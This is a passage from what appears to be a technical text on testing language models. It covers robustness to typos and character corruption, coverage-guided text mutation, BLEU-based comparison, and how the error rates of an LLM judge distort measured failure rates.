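| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 55% |

The strongest model lost the fewest points but had the largest relative increase in wrong answers, even though most of its written reasoning suggested it had noticed the typing errors. These are small or older models, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. A typing error can also turn one word into another, which may make the expected answer wrong.

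Counting changed answers gives different results from measuring accuracy. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small language models built for quick decisions by corrupting 20% of the characters in their input. The corruption changed 16.0% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% for one with 4 billion and 6.0% for one with 9 billion. For the smallest model, at most 3% of medical triage decisions changed, because the descriptions contained several clues to the same answer, while 28% changed on HANS, a set of logic questions with two possible answers.

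Accuracy on HANS fell by 16 points. With two possible answers, every changed answer either introduces an error or corrects one, so about 22 of the 28 points of changed answers were new errors and 6 were corrections. An oracle that counted every changed answer as a failure would have overstated the number of new errors by more than a quarter.

Ren and colleagues also tried coverage guidance on text. They generated 10,000 mutated texts from 1,000 seeds by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They left out word swaps, which can change the meaning of a sentence such as "I saw a man with a telescope".

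| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from all three metrics together is 29%, which is too large to be chance unless the failures came from very few seeds. But as with DeepStellar, changes may have built up only in the guided runs, because those runs put texts that raised coverage back in the queue. More texts return to the queue with three metrics than with one, and very few return with ordinary neuron coverage, which is nearly full from the start. The number of failures follows the same order, with the fewest under neuron coverage, more under a single metric, and the most under all three.

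### When the answer is free text

Most people use language models to write, and two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. A model may even answer the same prompt differently the second time, so the tester should run the original prompt several times to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt hasn't changed.

Comparing an output's wording with a reference text is simple but crude. For translation and summaries, Ren and colleagues used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the two texts share. BLEU fell by 7.11% with random mutation and 10.65% with all three metrics. Some of this fall may not reflect errors, because a correct translation in different words also lowers BLEU.

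The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the answer. Song and colleagues did this for two of their tasks, using a version of GPT-3 trained to assess truthfulness and GPT-3.5 to assess summaries of code. Suppose a fraction $p$ of answers are really failures, the judge recognises a share $s$ of them, and it wrongly fails a share $f$ of the good answers. The tester then sees a failure rate of

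$$
p_{\text{seen}} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p_{\text{seen}} - f}{s - f}.
$$

If the true failure rate is 2%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good answers would report a rate of 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported failures would be false. That share grows as real failures become rarer. Correcting the rate requires people to mark a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including the passes, to estimate $s$ and $f$.

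Judges' mistakes also make any internal signal look less accurate than it is when a tester checks it against their verdicts. If half the answers are truly bad and the judge mislabels a random 10% of each kind, a detector with a real AUC of 0.75 will appear to have an AUC of 0.70. LUNA's figures for question answering and code summaries could be slightly too low for this reason.

Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. A judge may favour longer answers, answers in its own style or whichever answer comes first. The judge is also a neural network that reads text, so the mutation under test can affect it too. If it is given the misspelled question, a changed verdict could come from either model, so the tester should give it the original question. Tasks that need no judge are safer, where they are possible. Song and colleagues ran generated code against test cases, and Le Mercier and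 colleagues asked true-or-false questions.
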